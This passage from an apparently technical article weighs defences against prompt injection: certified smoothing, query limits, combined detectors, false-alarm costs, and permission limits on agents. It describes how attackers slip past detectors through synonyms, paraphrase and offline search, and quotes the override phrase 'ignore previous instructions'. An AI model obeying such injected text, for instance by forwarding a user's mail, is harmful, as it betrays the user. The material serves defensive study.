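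Random deletion works with any detector. A program makes many copies of the input, deletes each word with probability d, and lets the detector classify what remains. The majority decides. Now let an attacker replace r words, and apply the same random deletions to the original and the altered text. With probability dʳ, the deletions remove all the words that differ, and the two remainders are identical. In the worst case, the attacker wins all the other votes. If a share v of the copies voted to block the original, the detector is certain to block the altered text as well when

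v − (1 − dʳ) > 0.5.

With v = 0.95 and d = 0.9, five replacements leave at least 0.54 of the votes, but six could leave only 0.48. The certificate therefore covers any five replacements the attacker chooses. For added words, the guaranteed share is v·dʳ, so the certificate covers six. Good word attacks on spam filters typically needed more than that.

In *AdaptDel*, Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025) extend such certificates to deletion rates that vary with text length, since longer texts can lose more words and remain recognisable. They report that the median number of texts a certificate covers grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. That could mean only about five more edits, because in a 200-word text with a vocabulary of 50,000, each additional replacement multiplies the number of covered texts by more than a million.

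This kind of defence lowers accuracy and requires more computation. *MaskPure* (2024) reports results for an earlier method that hides words behind a placeholder instead of deleting them. On news topics, hiding 40% of the words gave 96.2% accuracy and a median certificate of one word. Hiding 90% lowered accuracy to 91.1% and raised the median to five words. The classifier also has to process many copies of each input to estimate the vote.

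Deletion would probably harm injection detection more. A few words such as "match" and "goal" can show that an article is about sport, but the chance that all three words of "ignore previous instructions" remain after 90% deletion is one in a thousand. A detector that flagged any text containing one of them would block a great deal of harmless text.

A certificate covers only the edits it specifies, so a paraphrase that changes twenty words falls outside it, even if the payload still works. It also guarantees only that the verdict stays the same, not that the verdict is correct. If a large majority of the detector's votes label an attack as harmless, that wrong verdict is certified too.

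Tests with particular attacks can suggest more protection than the certificate guarantees. *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications* (2023) found that random masking withstood attacks best with a single masked copy of the text and became more vulnerable with more copies. The paper concludes that the randomness had mostly disrupted the attack program. *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (2023) reports that a different attack, MAYA, cut a randomly masked news classifier's accuracy to 19.8%.

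### Giving the attacker less feedback

An operator can hide the detector's score without any downside for users and still keep it for internal review. This removes the guidance that greedy and genetic searches need, but label-only attacks such as the one by Guo and colleagues still work.

Hiding scores works better when combined with a query limit and a detector that rarely misses. Suppose a detector catches 99.9% of the versions an attacker submits, and the operator locks an account after 20 blocked inputs. An attacker who submits random versions has about a 2% chance of success per account and needs about 50 accounts on average. The limit can also lock out ordinary users. At a 1% false positive rate, someone who sends 2,000 harmless inputs will have about 20 of them blocked, so the count has to expire after a while.

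*Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* proposes adding random noise to the detector's internal calculations, which makes small changes in the score harder to measure. An attacker can counter this by repeating each query and averaging the scores. If the noise gives the score a standard deviation of 0.05 and an edit lowers the score by 0.02, the attacker needs about 50 repetitions of each text before the difference reaches two standard errors. The attacker can still search this way, but the repetitions can quickly use up a query budget.

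*Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) describes a detector that becomes stricter with sources that send many inputs scoring just below the threshold. In a software test with a threshold of 0.70, ten inputs from one source scored 0.65 and passed. The detector then lowered the threshold for that source and blocked its next input, which scored 0.63. An input with the same score from another source still passed. The test shows that the mechanism works as intended, but it doesn't show that the mechanism stops real attackers, who can switch accounts. If many people share a source, an attacker could also deliberately send inputs that score just below the threshold to get other people's harmless inputs blocked.

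None of these limits affects an attacker who downloads the detector and searches offline. Someone who plants an injection in a public web page may not need many queries either, because many agents may read the same page.

### Combining detectors that fail differently

Suppose two detectors each miss 10% of attacks and block 1% of benign inputs. If their errors are independent, an application that blocks whatever either detector flags will miss 1% of attacks and block about 2% of benign inputs. If both detectors miss the same attacks, the application will still miss 10%. Two encoders with similar training data are a poor combination because they tend to miss the same attacks.

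Munirathinam tested a tool that combines very different signals from 34 detectors. One detector compares the input with known attack phrases, allowing for listed synonyms, and another looks for sudden changes in writing style. The first caught 19 of 20 attacks, but it caught none after Munirathinam replaced the important words with synonyms that weren't on its list. The second caught all 20, but it needs at least 100 tokens, and shorter versions of the attacks had fewer. The whole tool still caught all 20 shorter attacks, and 14 of them with its trained classifier switched off.

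These attacks targeted one detector at a time. An attacker with feedback from the complete tool could optimise against all its parts at once, as Nasr and colleagues' search did against a detector and an agent. The samples are also tiny, and Munirathinam wrote the attacks as well as developing the tool. On 30 business documents with paraphrased injections, the style detector caught none, while the combination without the trained classifier caught 22. Each added detector can also add false alarms. The phrase-matching detector raised the number of NotInject prompts wrongly blocked from 3 to 13 of 339.

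### What false alarms cost

Suppose an application receives a million benign inputs and 100 attacks. At a 1% false positive rate (FPR), the detector raises 10,000 false alarms. Even if it catches 95 of the attacks, fewer than one alarm in 100 is real, and a reviewer who spends a minute on each alarm will need about 168 hours. The FPR would have to be about 0.01% for half of the alarms to be real. A tester would need about 30,000 benign inputs without a false alarm to show with 95% confidence that a detector's FPR is that low.

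Raising the threshold doesn't always help. Shire and Kim tried every threshold for their three detectors, and none gave both an F1 of at least 0.95 on ordinary test data and an FPR of at most 10% on 872 difficult but harmless prompts. They collected these prompts from public sources by topic, such as security, system prompts and instructions. With F1 at 0.95 or more, the lowest FPRs were 22.6% and 27.7% for the two encoders, averaged over five training runs, and 24.1% for the word-counting detector.

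In one run of the better encoder, about a third of all the difficult harmless prompts, including hand-written ones, scored 0.9 or higher, far above the 0.5 threshold. Rescaling the scores to make them better probability estimates did not change the number of false alarms at that threshold. ProtectAI-v2, which Shire and Kim didn't train, blocked only 8.3% of the 872 prompts at its default threshold, but its F1 was 0.90. WARD's low false positive rate suggests that the conflict may be less severe for newer detectors, but that rate comes from ordinary web tasks, not from prompts chosen to resemble attacks.

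Long documents give a detector more chances to raise a false alarm. If it splits a contract into 40 pieces and has an independent 1% chance of wrongly flagging each, it will flag 33% of harmless contracts. Heimann, Taylor and Jacob (2026), in *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*, tested eleven detectors on 683 commercial contracts and 510 public ones. Two flagged more than 90% of the commercial contracts and all of the public ones. ProtectAI-v2 flagged 61% and 43% respectively. Contracts are full of commands, and a standard legal opening raised ProtectAI-v2's score almost as much as an explicit order to ignore previous instructions. The smaller Prompt-Guard-2 model flagged no contracts, but it also detected almost none of the attacks.

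Adding a second model can remove many false alarms. Heimann and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 screen the contracts and Claude Opus 4.8 review only those that Haiku flagged. Together they caught 90% of the attacks with no false positives, at less than a sixth of the cost of using Opus for everything. However, Opus never reviews a contract that Haiku passes, so an attacker only has to fool Haiku, and the test didn't include an attacker who tried to do so.

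### Measures that need no detection

A parameterised query prevents SQL injection without recognising it. For the login form, the application first sends the database a query with placeholders:

`SELECT * FROM users WHERE username = ? AND password = ?`

The database turns this into a syntax tree with two empty places for values. The application then sends the name and password separately, and the database fills them in without parsing them as SQL. If someone enters the text that got the attacker in at the beginning, the database compares it with the stored password and finds no match. Rewriting the payload doesn't help the attacker, because the protection doesn't depend on what the text looks like.

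Developers have to change every query that pastes user text into a string, and missing even one can leave the application open to injection. Placeholders also work only for values, so if users can choose which column to sort by, for example, the application has to select the column name from a fixed list. A detector is still useful in front of old software that nobody can safely change.

Language models have no exact equivalent, for the reason David C gives. StruQ (short for "structured queries") marks instructions and data separately and trains the model to obey only the instructions. The model learns this separation from examples, so it can wrongly reject legitimate requests or obey injected ones. The StruQ model that Li and colleagues tested refused harmless questions that came late in a prompt, and most of the adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues succeeded against Meta SecAlign, which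 also relies on training. *INFUSE* (2026) describes two measures that need no retraining. One puts markers around untrusted text, and the other has a model rewrite that text as neutral information while keeping code and numbers unchanged. Both still depend on a language model treating the text as intended.

Other measures limit what a model can do after it has obeyed an injection. Munirathinam lists several, including FIDES, which labels data by confidentiality and trustworthiness, and ClawGuard, which checks each tool call against rules that the user has confirmed. For example, an agent that summarises incoming email could have no permission to send any. An injection could still falsify the summary, but it couldn't make the agent forward the user's messages to the attacker. This restriction holds however the attacker words the injection, but it also prevents the agent from replying to email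 on its own.
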